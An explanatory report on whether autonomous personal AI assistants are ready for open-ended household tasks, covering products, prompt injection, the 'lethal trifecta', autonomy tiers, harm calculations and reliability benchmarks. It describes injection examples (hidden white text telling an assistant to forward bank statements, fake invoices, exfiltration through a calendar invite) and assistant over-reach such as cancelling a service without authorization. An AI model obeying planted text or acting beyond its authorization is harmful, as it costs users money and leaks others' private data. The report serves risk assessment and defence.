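# When an autonomous personal assistant is ready for open-ended tasks: reliability, resistance to manipulation, and the evidence needed

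## What an autonomous personal assistant is and how it goes wrong

An autonomous personal assistant is an AI system that pursues a person's goals over time, using that person's accounts and data, without waiting for instructions at each step. It is built on a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce more of it. Ordinary software gives the model tools (a web browser, a mail account, a way to pay) and keeps it running after the person has closed the app. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots*, the assistant differs from a chatbot because it keeps working when the user stops talking instead of waiting for the next message.

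An assistant that can read somebody's mail and pay their bills can also misread the mail and pay the wrong bill, quite possibly while its owner isn't watching. Before leaving it to pursue a goal unsupervised, a sensible person would want to know how often it fails, how badly, and what happens when a stranger tries to make it fail. Measuring ordinary failures takes different evidence from testing resistance to manipulation, and much of the difficulty of judging whether an assistant is ready comes from treating the two as one question.

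### The products so far

Products of this kind are about a year old. In November 2025, Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first one to attract a mass following. Its popularity surged in January 2026, and after several name changes it became OpenClaw on 30 January. OpenClaw is free, open-source software. People run it on their own computers, connect it to a language model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and give it instructions through a messaging app like Signal or Telegram. Anyone may install it, but one of its maintainers has warned people who don't know how to use a command line not to use it.

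The big companies then built hosted versions that need no technical skill. Google was first, announcing Gemini Spark in May 2026 in *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026). Spark could search and forward Gmail messages, answer calendar invitations and use websites through a remote browser, according to Business Standard's *Gemini Spark arrives for Google AI Ultra users*, and at first it was available only to US subscribers on the most expensive plan. Google stopped promoting the Spark name in October, as Infobae's *Gemini tiene nuevos nombres* (2026) reported, and the feature is now a setting called Task in the Gemini app. *Gemini Spark* (2026), one observer's notes on the product, recorded that month that it still required a paid plan and was unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria. A free version has since begun to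 reach users in the US, Japan, Korea, Canada, Australia and India, according to Google's *Put Gemini to work for you*.

Meta released Muse in the US on 8 September 2026, according to The News International's *Mark Zuckerberg brings AI-powered shopping to UK with Muse* (2026). It can open a browser, fill in forms, send email and pay with a single-use card number, and most uses are free. British adults got access in November through the app or WhatsApp, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026). UA.News' *Meta launches Muse AI agent in Mexico* reports a launch there too.

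OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). Each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps (The Indian Express). At first, only Pro and Business Premium subscribers and some enterprise customers could use them. On 2 December, OpenAI began extending them to the $20-a-month Plus plan (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users*, 2026). Eligible subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK can now have them too, but OpenAI would give no date for free accounts (Engadget, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*).

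All three hosted products check with the user before important actions such as a purchase, according to their makers. But they are starting to ask less often. Google lets people mark routine steps, such as adding cereal to a grocery cart, as always allowed, and PYMNTS quotes OpenAI as saying that dots now ask less often for permission the user has already given.

### The working loop

In a hypothetical example, someone connects an assistant to their email account, calendar and payment card, types "keep my household bills low", and goes to work.

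A message from the user can start the assistant. Spark, for example, also runs on schedules, which Business Standard describes as tied to a set time or an event. In the household, the event is an email from the broadband company, which is raising its price from $45 to $62 a month.

The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, now assembles a long text from the provider's standing instructions, the user's goal, notes from earlier sessions (the assistant's memory), descriptions of the available tools, and the new email. The model reads the text and produces a continuation, which is often a request, in a fixed format, to use a tool, such as a web search for broadband deals at the household's address. The harness runs the search, adds the results to the end of the text and gives it all back to the model, which produces its next request. That might be to open a comparison site,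 check the calendar for a morning when somebody will be home for the broadband engineer, or write to the company. The cycle repeats until the model produces a closing message or a question for the user, or until the harness stops it.

The assistant acts as the user at every step. The harness signs in with the user's passwords or access keys, so an email it sends comes from the user's address and an order it places is charged to the user's card. Dots use saved passwords without exposing them to the model, according to The Indian Express, and Meta makes the same claim for Muse. This protects the password but doesn't limit what the model can request once the account is open.

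Errors can also carry over from one step of the loop to the next. Someone who asks a chatbot a question can check the answer before acting on it, but an assistant may base its next step on its research before anyone has looked at it, as Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* points out. If the assistant misreads a price on the comparison site, it may cancel the old contract because of that mistake.

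### Bounded and open-ended tasks

If the owner had asked only for a draft reply to the broadband company, the task would have been bounded. The assistant would have read one email and written one draft, and the owner would have checked it before it was sent. "Keep my household bills low" is an open-ended task because the owner gives a goal and the assistant chooses the steps, the sources it reads and when to stop. The task may never end, and in any given month the assistant might compare electricity tariffs, negotiate with the car insurer, cancel a streaming service, or conclude that there's nothing worth doing.

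Companies already sell their assistants for roughly this job. Meta lists "lowering a bill" among the things Muse does. *Put Gemini to work for you*, a Google employee's account of using the assistant, describes a surprise electric bill of $389. He gave Gemini access to the utility company's website and asked it to analyse the old statements in his email. It traced the cost to a heat pump that was coming on at about 4 p.m., in the middle of peak pricing. The result was useful, but the task was close to bounded, since he named the material and wanted an explanation. Switching the family to a different tariff based on that explanation would have been a more open-ended task.

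The difference is authorization, meaning what the user has permitted the assistant to read, do and spend, as the user would reasonably understand it. A bounded task mostly makes its authorization clear. The household's five-word request leaves nearly all of it unstated, including whether the assistant may sign a two-year contract or pay an exit fee now to save more later. Tom's Guide suggests telling a dot that a budget is a limit on spending, not permission to buy, and that being asked to draft a message to the internet provider does not permit it to threaten to leave. Most people would think both points too obvious to write down, so they would probably leave them out of their instructions.

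### Four sources of harm

The assistant might leave the household worse off through an ordinary mistake. For example, it could misread a table of tariffs and move the electricity to a plan that is cheap overnight but expensive at four in the afternoon, when the heat pump runs. It would still be trying to do what the owner wanted, within what the owner had allowed. Google acknowledges that its testing has not eliminated this kind of mistake.

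An assistant over-reaches when it acts outside its authorization without an attacker causing it to. Here the assistant notices that nobody has opened a streaming service for two months and cancels it, giving up an old rate that the company no longer offers. The bills go down and the assistant carries out the cancellation correctly, so a test that scored only savings would count this as a success. More capable models may still over-reach. In September, an OpenAI safety executive said the company was holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar of staying within ..." (quoted by CBS News).

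The money may also have been lost to manipulation, where somebody steers the assistant through untrusted content, which is anything it reads that neither the user nor the provider wrote. For example, an email that looks like it came from the energy company offers a discount for settling the account today at a new payment page, and the assistant pays a stranger. A false but plausible story is enough to cause this, even if the email contains no hidden command.

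Finally, the failure may have nothing to do with the model. A thief could use a password leaked from another website to log in to the owner's assistant account and read the owner's mail. The harness could also have a bug. The technology site The Register criticized OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, for leaving stored passwords and access keys unencrypted, a weakness that any program can have.

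These failures can be hard to tell apart from the outside. *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (The Paypers, 2026) summarizes complaints from Meta's own staff that Reuters reported before Muse's British launch. In one case, Muse delivered a message containing random bank balances. Most of the complaints apparently stem from a bug that Meta has since fixed, but it is unclear from the summary whether the balances belonged to real people, which would be a leak, or were made up by the model.

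Each of these sources of harm needs its own kind of test. Running the same task a thousand times on emails that contain no attack gives a fair estimate of how often the assistant makes mistakes. It gives very little information about manipulation, because an attacker keeps rewriting an email until it works and then sends that version to everybody. No test of the model measures the risk that someone steals a password.

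### Instructions and data in one text

Manipulation exploits the way language models take in text. Older software had a related problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a badly written site passes them to the database as if its programmer had written them. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command and the text from the form separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

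A language model has no such separation. The provider's rules, the owner's goal and the broadband company's email reach it as one sequence, and it works out what to do next from the whole sequence. Providers mark the source of each part and train their models to take the marks into account. This training produces a tendency, perhaps a strong one, but an attacker can search for wording that defeats it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that, for this reason, developers may never be able to stop the attack as completely as they can stop SQL injection.

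In prompt injection, an attacker places text in untrusted content to make the assistant act for the attacker instead of its user. Security researchers often call this indirect prompt injection because the hostile text arrives in a document and isn't typed by the user. For example, an attacker could add a line of white text, invisible to the user, at the bottom of a household bill, with an instruction for any AI system that handles the account to forward the last three bank statements to a given address. Job applicants have already tried using white text to get better ratings from recruiters' software.

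An assistant can't simply ignore every request it finds in an email, because many useful emails contain requests. If a utility writes "Send us a meter reading by Friday to avoid an estimated bill," the assistant should act on it even though the owner never mentioned it. So the assistant has to judge which outside requests serve the owner's goal, and a clever attacker will write one that appears to serve it. Tom's Guide recommends a standing rule that a dot treat instructions in emails and on websites as untrusted. The rule probably helps, but it is only more text in the sequence the model processes, and the same article warns that a privacy instruction does not restrict access.

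### The lethal trifecta

How much damage an injection can do depends on what else the assistant can reach. Simon Willison, the programmer who popularized the term "prompt injection" in 2022, later gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a channel through which data can leave. When an assistant has all three, an attacker can use planted text to make the model find private data and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, though a model without an outbound channel may still follow the attacker's instructions.

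An email account supplies the whole trifecta because it holds private messages, anyone can write to it, and it can send mail. Data can also get out in less obvious ways. If the assistant opens a web address that contains an account number, whoever runs the site receives the number. OpenAI restricts dots to reading while they look for useful work in the background, and The Indian Express reports that in this mode they cannot send messages, change anything in an app or control the browser. This blocks the most direct ways for data to get out while the mode is on. But a household assistant that always stayed in this mode could find a cheaper broadband deal but couldn't sign up for it.

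Removing the other parts of the trifecta would also make the task impossible, since the bills are private data and the competing offers are untrusted content. The payment card adds a danger that the trifecta does not cover, because the trifecta concerns data theft. A thief can steal money without extracting any data, by sending a convincing invoice to an assistant that has the power to pay it.

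## Deciding which failures to tolerate and how often

Anyone who releases an assistant with access to email and a payment card accepts some number of wrong payments, lost contracts and leaked letters, whether or not they have worked out how many. It is better to work this out before testing, because a team that sees its results first will be tempted to decide that whatever it got is safe enough. To do this, the team needs to know what the assistant can do, how much harm each kind of mistake would do, and how many chances the assistant will have to make it.

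### What the assistant can do

The first step is to list the assistant's possible actions by their effects in the world. Listing on-screen steps is not much use, since nearly everything in a browser is a click. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that even a click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation.

A list of tools can also mislead. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) ran prompt injections against an assistant in a simulated office, with and without a defence that removed dangerous tools such as the one for sending email. By the test's scoring, attacks succeeded 40% of the time without the defence and never with it. But in one run with the defence, the assistant still achieved the attacker's goal by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event, which the scoring missed because it looked only for an email. An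 entry such as "sends information to an outsider" would cover both the email and the invitation.

For the household, the list might begin like this:

| Effect | Can the household undo it? | What a mistake could cost | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads bills and statements | Nothing changes | Nothing, unless the contents get out later | Anyone the mail mentions |
| Saves a draft reply | Yes | A few minutes | The user |
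| Puts the engineer's visit in the calendar | Yes, until somebody relies on it | A wasted morning | The household and the engineer |
| Sends an email | No | Anything from embarrassment to a leaked bank statement | The user, the recipient, anyone it mentions |
| Pays a bill | Only if the payee or the bank cooperates | Up to the card's limit | The user, perhaps the bank |
| Cancels a contract | Often not on the old terms | A cheap rate, or the service itself | Everyone in the house |

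It is easy to overestimate what the household can undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, call an action restorable only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, whoever acted can restore that state alone, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. An email to an outsider can't meet the last condition, even if somebody deletes it a minute later. When they tested several supposed undo operations, reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and restoring a saved copy of a file erased edits that somebody else had made in the meantime. The ratings were also hard to agree on. Sufi reviewed 148 entries in the pair's own draft catalogue of tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, and matched the draft on only 75. He put another 67 in a class that is harder to undo.

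The size of a loss depends on more than the money involved. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing whether AI agents act with awareness of risk, also grades an action by how many people or systems it affects, how vulnerable they are, and how much else depends on them. Cancelling an old landline to save $20 a month can be serious if a grandmother's emergency alarm uses it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) treats data sensitivity as a separate category, because reading a bank record changes nothing but still gives the agent access to private information.

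Some of the people who bear these losses never signed up for the assistant. Suppose the owner's sister once emailed her about a medical diagnosis. An attacker who takes over the assistant can have it forward that email. The owner can reasonably risk her own money for lower bills, but she can't accept the risk for her sister, who gets none of the savings and probably doesn't know the assistant exists. The provider therefore has to set the tolerance for harm to other people, and it should be stricter than the one users set for themselves.

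The list also needs to record exposure to untrusted content, which depends on the session as much as on the action. Everything the model has read sits in one text, so a hostile line on a comparison site at nine o'clock can affect a payment at ten. Waghmare and Sufi built software that accounts for this. Once a session has read data, the software treats any action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed old test logs through it and found that it would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could trace, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that requires approval before any change. It added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. The logs all came from one fairly old model and nobody reran the attacks, but the result suggests that tracking what the assistant has already read is worthwhile.

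### Four tiers of autonomy

The list sorts into four tiers of autonomy. At the read-only tier, the assistant reads and reports back. At the reversible tier, it can also write drafts and make changes that the user can easily undo. At the approval tier, it can take actions that are costly or that reach other people, once the user has approved each one. At the open-ended tier, it chooses and carries out such actions itself, and the user hears about them afterwards.

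"Keep my household bills low" is a request for the open-ended tier, although the household would get much of the benefit from the approval tier. The household could also use different tiers for different tasks. It could give the assistant read-only access to the bank account, let it draft emails, and let it change the grocery cart freely until checkout.

The best known of the other scales of this kind is by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Their five levels describe the user's role, from operator, who directs the work, through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, who can only watch or press an emergency off-switch. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, so a developer can make a very capable agent stop and ask before every step.

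The scale measures only how much the user is involved, though. An assistant that reads tariffs all night unsupervised could rank at the top even if it can't change anything. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, address this by crossing the five roles with five levels of reach, which include read-only access, writes that are easy to reverse, and writes that are hard to reverse, such as payments. They consider an unsupervised read-only monitor workable even under strict regulation, while an unsupervised agent that makes hard-to-reverse changes faces the highest barriers in their scheme. On this grid, the four tiers first increase reach, then add approval when mistakes become hard to reverse, and remove it only in the open-ended tier.

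Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, wrote a scale for use inside ExxonMobil that grades what an agent is allowed to do separately from what it can do. At the third level, an agent's actions must have human approval, be reversible, or include some other way to limit the damage. At the fourth, people set goals and limits but don't approve individual steps, even irreversible ones. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at the third level or below.

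| Tier | User's role (Feng and colleagues) | Reach (Safin and Balta) | Permission (Zheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Any | Level 3, read-only | Level 2, advice |
| Reversible actions and drafts | Any | Level 4, reversible writes | Level 3, supervised action |
| Outward or costly actions with approval | Approver | Level 5, costly writes | Level 3, supervised action |
| Open-ended action without approval | Observer, roughly | Level 5, costly writes | Level 4, goals and limits only |

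The match with "observer" is rough because a user at the open-ended tier can still change the goal or tell the assistant to stop doing something. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares other scales, some of which grade autonomy by the range of tasks a system can perform. Those scales are less useful for setting a failure tolerance because they describe what a system can do more than what it is allowed to do.

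An agent that acts without approval can still have limits. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an agent acts alone only within a "bounded authority envelope". *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) goes further and requires software to block any action outside the envelope. It counts a system as having human approval only if the logs show that people really considered the requests. A setting that makes the system ask is not enough. By that standard, an assistant is already at the open-ended tier if its household approves every request without considering it.

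Feng and colleagues leave open how an assistant that must ask before consequential actions can recognize them, which may be difficult. Listing these actions in advance spares the model much of that judgement. Open-ended tasks will still produce actions that nobody thought to list, and for these Waghmare and Sufi sensibly suggest treating any unrecognized action as irreversible by default.

### Working out a tolerance

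The basic calculation is the one that insurers use:

**expected harm = exposures × failure rate × loss**

Exposures are the occasions in a year when a particular failure could happen. The failure rate is the share of those occasions when it does, and the loss is the average cost per failure.

This example uses invented numbers to estimate how often outsiders would take over a household assistant. The assistant reads 30 messages a day from outsiders, or about 11,000 a year. If 1 in 1,000 is hostile, it faces about 11 manipulation attempts a year. If 1% of them succeed, the result is 11 × 0.01 = 0.11 takeovers per user-year (one person using the assistant for one year).

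At this rate, an owner would have about one takeover every nine years, which she might well accept. A provider with 10 million users would have about 1.1 million a year, or 3,000 a day.

Suppose the provider decides it can tolerate one takeover per 1,000 user-years. With 11 attempts a year, the attack success rate can be at most 0.001 ÷ 11, or about 0.009%. That is roughly 110 times lower than 1%, and confirming it would take tens of thousands of test attempts. Even then, 10,000 of the 10 million users would suffer a takeover every year.

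The answer changes in proportion to the guesses. If only 1 message in 10,000 is hostile, the provider can tolerate an attack success rate of 0.09%, but if 1 in 100 is hostile, the rate can be no higher than 0.0009%. The hostile share will also change, because criminals will send more of these emails if assistants start paying them. The provider will then need to revise any tolerance based on this year's mail.

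The takeovers won't arrive at a steady 3,000 a day either, because once an email works, attackers send it to everybody, and every copy of the assistant runs on the same model. The provider might see few takeovers for months and then a very large number in one weekend, with the same yearly total. It would need enough staff to handle that weekend and a way to switch off payments for all users at once.

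Ordinary mistakes need a separate calculation because the exposures are different. Suppose the assistant makes ten changes a month to the household's accounts, gets 2% of them wrong, and each error costs $25 to fix. The expected harm is 120 × 0.02 × $25 = $60 a year. If the assistant also saves the household $300 a year, the owner comes out ahead. A failure rate that would be disastrous for manipulation may therefore be acceptable for ordinary mistakes.

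Each row of the list needs its own measured failure rate. A rate measured on low-stakes tasks would be a safe upper estimate for high-stakes ones only if assistants were more careful when more was at stake, and the evidence suggests they are not. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models with planted instructions from people who had no authority to give them. On average, the agents carried out the instructions in 45.9% of runs when the action was reversible and in 44.8% when it moved money or credentials.

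### What a spending cap changes

Suppose a takeover costs the household $2,000 on average, another invented figure. At 0.11 takeovers a year, the expected harm is $220 per user-year. If the owner gives the assistant a card that stops working after $50 until she tops it up, and she notices a theft before topping it up, a takeover can't cost more than $50 in card payments. The expected harm then falls to at most $5.50 per user-year.

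To get the same reduction without a cap, the provider would need a better model that cut the attack success rate from 1% to 0.025%, a fortyfold improvement. That might take years of research, whereas the cap is a card setting that works however cleverly the attacker writes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, applies the same reasoning in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, which states that the damage from any failure grows directly with the trust and permissions the user has granted. Singapore's IMDA, the government body responsible for information technology and media, likewise advises organizations to limit an agent's scope of impact early on.

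The household's broadband is going up to $62 a month, so the cap would stop the assistant from paying even that bill without asking. The owner would be back at the approval tier for most of what she wanted to hand over. A $400 cap would cover nearly all her bills, with an expected harm of $44. Setting the cap lets her choose how much risk to accept for convenience, a choice that a better model doesn't give her.

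A daily cap can also let larger losses build up over time. Under a limit of $50 a day, a thief can still take $350 a week. A two-year contract at $40 a month commits the household to $960 without a single payment above $50, so the limit ought to apply to commitments as well as payments. The cap also doesn't protect the sister's letter, because there are still 1.1 million takeovers a year, each with access to somebody's mail. The cap therefore makes it reasonable to tolerate more frequent card theft, but not more frequent leaks.

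### What an average hides

Two assistants could each cost their users an average of $100 a year in mistakes. The first makes 20 errors a year in every household, at $5 each. The second makes no errors in 999 out of 1,000 households and costs the remaining one $100,000. The formula gives them the same score, but almost anyone would prefer the first, because a family can absorb $100 a year and may never recover from losing $100,000.

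Attack success rates have the same weakness, since they count a saved note and a stolen document as one success each. Owiredu-Ashley regraded attacks by the worst thing the assistant did, on a scale from no harm, through reversible and irreversible actions, to giving outsiders access and chains of increasingly serious actions. One defence marked off untrusted text so that the model could tell it apart from instructions. On GPT-4o mini, an old and cheap model, it cut the attack success rate from 48% to 40%, but the number of runs in the two worst grades rose from one to three. With 50 runs in each condition, that rise could easily be chance, so it isn't good evidence that the defence makes the worst attacks more likely. It does show that the success rate can improve without any improvement in the worst outcomes.

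Large samples can mislead in the same way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at 998,481 actions by AI agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. But 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 actions, and Anthropic warns that its averages can obscure the riskier uses. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can often undo an edit. For an assistant that mostly sends emails and pays bills, the irreversible share would presumably be much larger.

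Some scoring schemes include a rule that stops a low average from hiding a severe risk. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility and how many people a failure could reach. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest risk class, whatever its average. Full authority to carry out transactions is enough for a 3, so any assistant with unrestricted use of a payment card goes in the highest class, whether it is good or bad. The rule is therefore more useful for deciding which assistants need the strictest controls than for deciding which are ready.

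Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, applies a similar idea to release decisions. His readiness index combines four scores, giving extra weight to low ones. Certain defects, such as a critical safety failure, also keep the final score below the release threshold however good the rest is. Bousetouane works for the company behind the software that calculates the index, so he has an interest in its adoption. But the principle that some losses need their own limit, outside the average, doesn't depend on his index, and it resolves the problem of the two assistants.

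### Choosing a yardstick

If the formula shows that an assistant will cost its users $44 a year, the provider still needs something to compare that figure with to decide whether it is acceptable.

A careful human assistant is the obvious standard of comparison. Bookkeepers and adult children already pay other people's bills, and nobody expects them to be perfect. The comparison is also a reminder that a household that delegates nothing will miss cheaper tariffs, pay late fees and fall for some fake invoices. But human mistakes are scattered, while an email that fools one copy of an AI assistant will probably fool many others. A fair comparison would also have to test people with the same inbox and the same goal, including the attacks, rather than rely on impressions of how careful they are.

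Payment-fraud rates are a useful benchmark because banks and card companies already tolerate some fraud and measure it in money. A provider could promise that an assistant's payments will be no more prone to fraud than the user's own. But customers tolerate card fraud partly because somebody else often refunds them. When an assistant pays a thief with the user's own card and password, the payment may look like one the user authorized, and it is less clear who should cover the loss. The policy group interface argues that responsibility should shift towards developers as agents become more autonomous and users lose control. It cites the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves liability from the person in the car to manufacturers or software developers once a vehicle is autonomous enough. Until something similar applies to assistants, matching the banks' fraud rate could still leave users worse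 off than bank customers. A fraud rate also doesn't count harms such as a leaked letter or a cancelled contract.

A stricter standard is that the assistant should cause no avoidable severe harm. This protects the one household in 1,000 and people who never agreed to any trade-off. Taken literally, though, it could rule out every assistant with access to an inbox and a payment card, because another precaution is always imaginable. The standard becomes workable if "avoidable" means that a known control, at a reasonable price, would have prevented the harm. A thief emptying the savings account is avoidable in this sense, because the assistant never needed the power to transfer savings. The standard doesn't limit small losses, so an assistant that wastes $5 a day would never violate it.

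It seems best to apply the severe-harm standard first and then use expected harm for the remaining failures. The provider would list the outcomes that no saving on bills could justify, such as draining the savings or sending a third party's medical letter to a stranger, and would withhold any tier that lacked a reasonable control against one of them. It would then set a yearly dollar budget for ordinary mistakes and small thefts, and a separate limit in events per 1,000 user-years for harms, such as leaks, that can't sensibly be priced. Human performance is a good check on the budget for ordinary mistakes, because people do the same work and errors are mostly independent, but it is a poor guide to manipulation, where errors tend to be correlated.

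## Measuring reliability when nobody is attacking

A yearly budget for ordinary mistakes is useful only if somebody measures how often the assistant makes them. Reliability is how consistently an assistant completes a task correctly over repeated attempts, with no attacker present. To measure it for the household, a tester would build a fake version of the household with an inbox, a calendar, a bank account and working imitations of the broadband companies' websites. The tester would ask the assistant to move the broadband to a cheaper deal, let it work without help, and then check the accounts to see whether the new contract has started, the old one has ended and the right amount has left the bank.

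One run isn't enough, because a model can take different steps each time it gets the same task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran every task five times, with the models' deliberate randomness turned off wherever the providers allowed it. Agents that could do a task still often failed to do it every time. So the tester has to restore the fake household to its starting state and repeat the task, preferably many times.

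### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The simplest measure is the single-attempt success rate, the share of attempts that pass, which researchers often write as pass@1. Repeated runs also give pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. A programmer who can test eight versions of a program and keep one that works may care most about pass@8. A household that relies on an assistant to pay a monthly bill needs every payment to work, so pass^k is the relevant figure.

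If a task succeeds in c of n runs, the standard estimate of pass^k for that task is

**C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)**

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. The tester works it out for each task and then averages over the tasks.

Suppose an assistant succeeds 90% of the time on every task. Its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 43%. Another assistant always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and never at the tenth, perhaps because it can't get past the water company's login page. Its average and its pass^8 are both 90%. Its owner can pay the water bill herself and stop worrying about the rest, but she would have to check everything the first assistant did. Pass@8 reverses the ranking, with almost 100% for the erratic assistant and 90% for the predictable one.

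The estimate is very noisy for a single task, though the errors cancel out over many tasks, so the average is sound. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, for which the formula gives a pass^8 of 2.2%, and treats this as the chance that eight users in a row are satisfied. But an agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed eight times in a row 16.8% of the time. With nine successes in the ten runs, the formula would have given 20%. The formula also gives zero for any task with fewer than k successes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which ran 507 business tasks 20 times each, plots (c/n)^k instead, which avoids the zeros but tends to overestimate.

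Pass^k comes from tau-bench, a test that Yao and colleagues published in 2024. One model plays a customer-service agent for an airline or a shop, another plays the customer, and a program compares the final database with the correct one. GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed fewer than half the tasks, and its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%. Those scores are now dated, but later tests have kept the method. *Claw-Eval* (2026) reports both pass@3 and pass^3, because a wide gap between them reveals tasks that an agent can do sometimes but not dependably.

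Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton examined whether newer models have closed this gap. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general research and file-handling tasks and 26 tau-bench airline tasks. They measure consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the success rate on each one. The erratic assistant above would score 0.64 and the predictable one 1. An assistant that failed every time would also score 1, so this score means little without the success rate.

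Consistency remained low, even among the newest models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model varies more between runs because it has more ways of doing a task. Their overall reliability score, which also covers robustness and predictability, rose only slightly over the two years, while accuracy rose much faster. They used only two sets of tasks and one harness for each, so the gap could be larger or smaller for a household assistant. A model capable enough never to fail would also be reliable, but the models they tested were far from that.

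### How errors compound

Switching broadband providers could easily take an assistant 100 steps. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and any error ruins the task, the chance of success is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37%. At 99.9% per step, it is 90%. This tenfold cut in the error rate would be hard to notice in a short demonstration.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the assistant repairs none of them. In practice, an assistant that clicks on the wrong tariff may notice the wrong price on the confirmation page and go back. If it catches and repairs nine errors in ten, its reliability per step effectively rises from 99% to 99.9%, and its chance of success rises to 90%. Repair is much less useful when it comes too late, such as when the assistant notices a wrong account number after the money has gone. Errors also aren't fully independent, since one misread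 price can affect many later steps.

There is little evidence that agents repair their errors well. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, found that models spent less than 7% of their effort on recovery and repair, and that they sometimes noticed a problem but submitted the work anyway. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), which altered websites to make tasks go wrong, found that failed runs were longer than successful ones for five of six text-based agents. This suggests that the agents tried to recover but failed.

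### Time horizons and long tasks

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks a model can complete. It estimates how long skilled people take to do each task in a set, mostly software tasks, then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve of the model's success rate against human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is always shorter. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours.

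This doesn't show that the model could be left to handle the bills alone for 16 hours. A model fails half of the tasks at its 50% horizon and one in five at its 80% horizon, while the invented household benefited overall with an error rate of 2%.

Software horizons are also a poor guide to errands. A programming task often comes with tests that the agent can run to check whether it has finished. An errand may depend on a fact in an old email and a badly designed website, and the agent can't run a test to confirm that a contract was cancelled. *OSWorld 2.0* found only a partial match between how long tasks take people and how well agents do them. Of the tasks that take a person less than 30 minutes, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. On one travel site, a person could easily close a moving pop-up, but the agent worked from screenshots, and the button had moved by the time it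 clicked.

*OSWorld 2.0* contains 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, an expense claim, the agent has to read the rules, match receipts to bank charges, notice an email that changes the task halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. The best setup, using Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of tasks in full but earned 54.8% in partial credit. No model in the breakdown by length fully completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. Models typically forgot a stated condition, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, or didn't check their work.

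For unattended work, the 20.6% matters more. Suppose the assistant finds a better broadband deal, fills in the form and signs the new contract, but never cancels the old contract. It might earn three-quarters of the marks, but the household would be paying for broadband twice. Partial credit is useful to developers tracking progress and to owners who will finish the job themselves.

Stronger models have come out since June, so these scores are probably too low for the best current assistants. Later results may not be directly comparable. *RSIAgent* (2026), for example, reports scores on an 82-task subset of a later release. The best setup in June cost about $72 a task in model fees, roughly what the household would pay over four months from the $17 monthly price rise it was trying to avoid.

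### The newest tests of personal assistants

Several tests from October and November 2026 come closer to household work. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks based on more than 10 million real requests to personal assistants, each set among a realistic mess of files, some of them outdated. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes 77 tasks on the live web, such as finding a flat to rent or planning a trip. *iPrefBench* (2026) gives phone agents 130 requests with missing details that the agent must infer from the user's history or ask about.

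| Test | Best full success | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Koc and colleagues | 62.5% (GPT-6 Astra) | Every item on the marking list |
| Huang and colleagues | 54.5% (Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1) | At least 85% overall, with no part below 3 out of 5 |
| *iPrefBench* | 47.7% | The task done correctly for this particular user |

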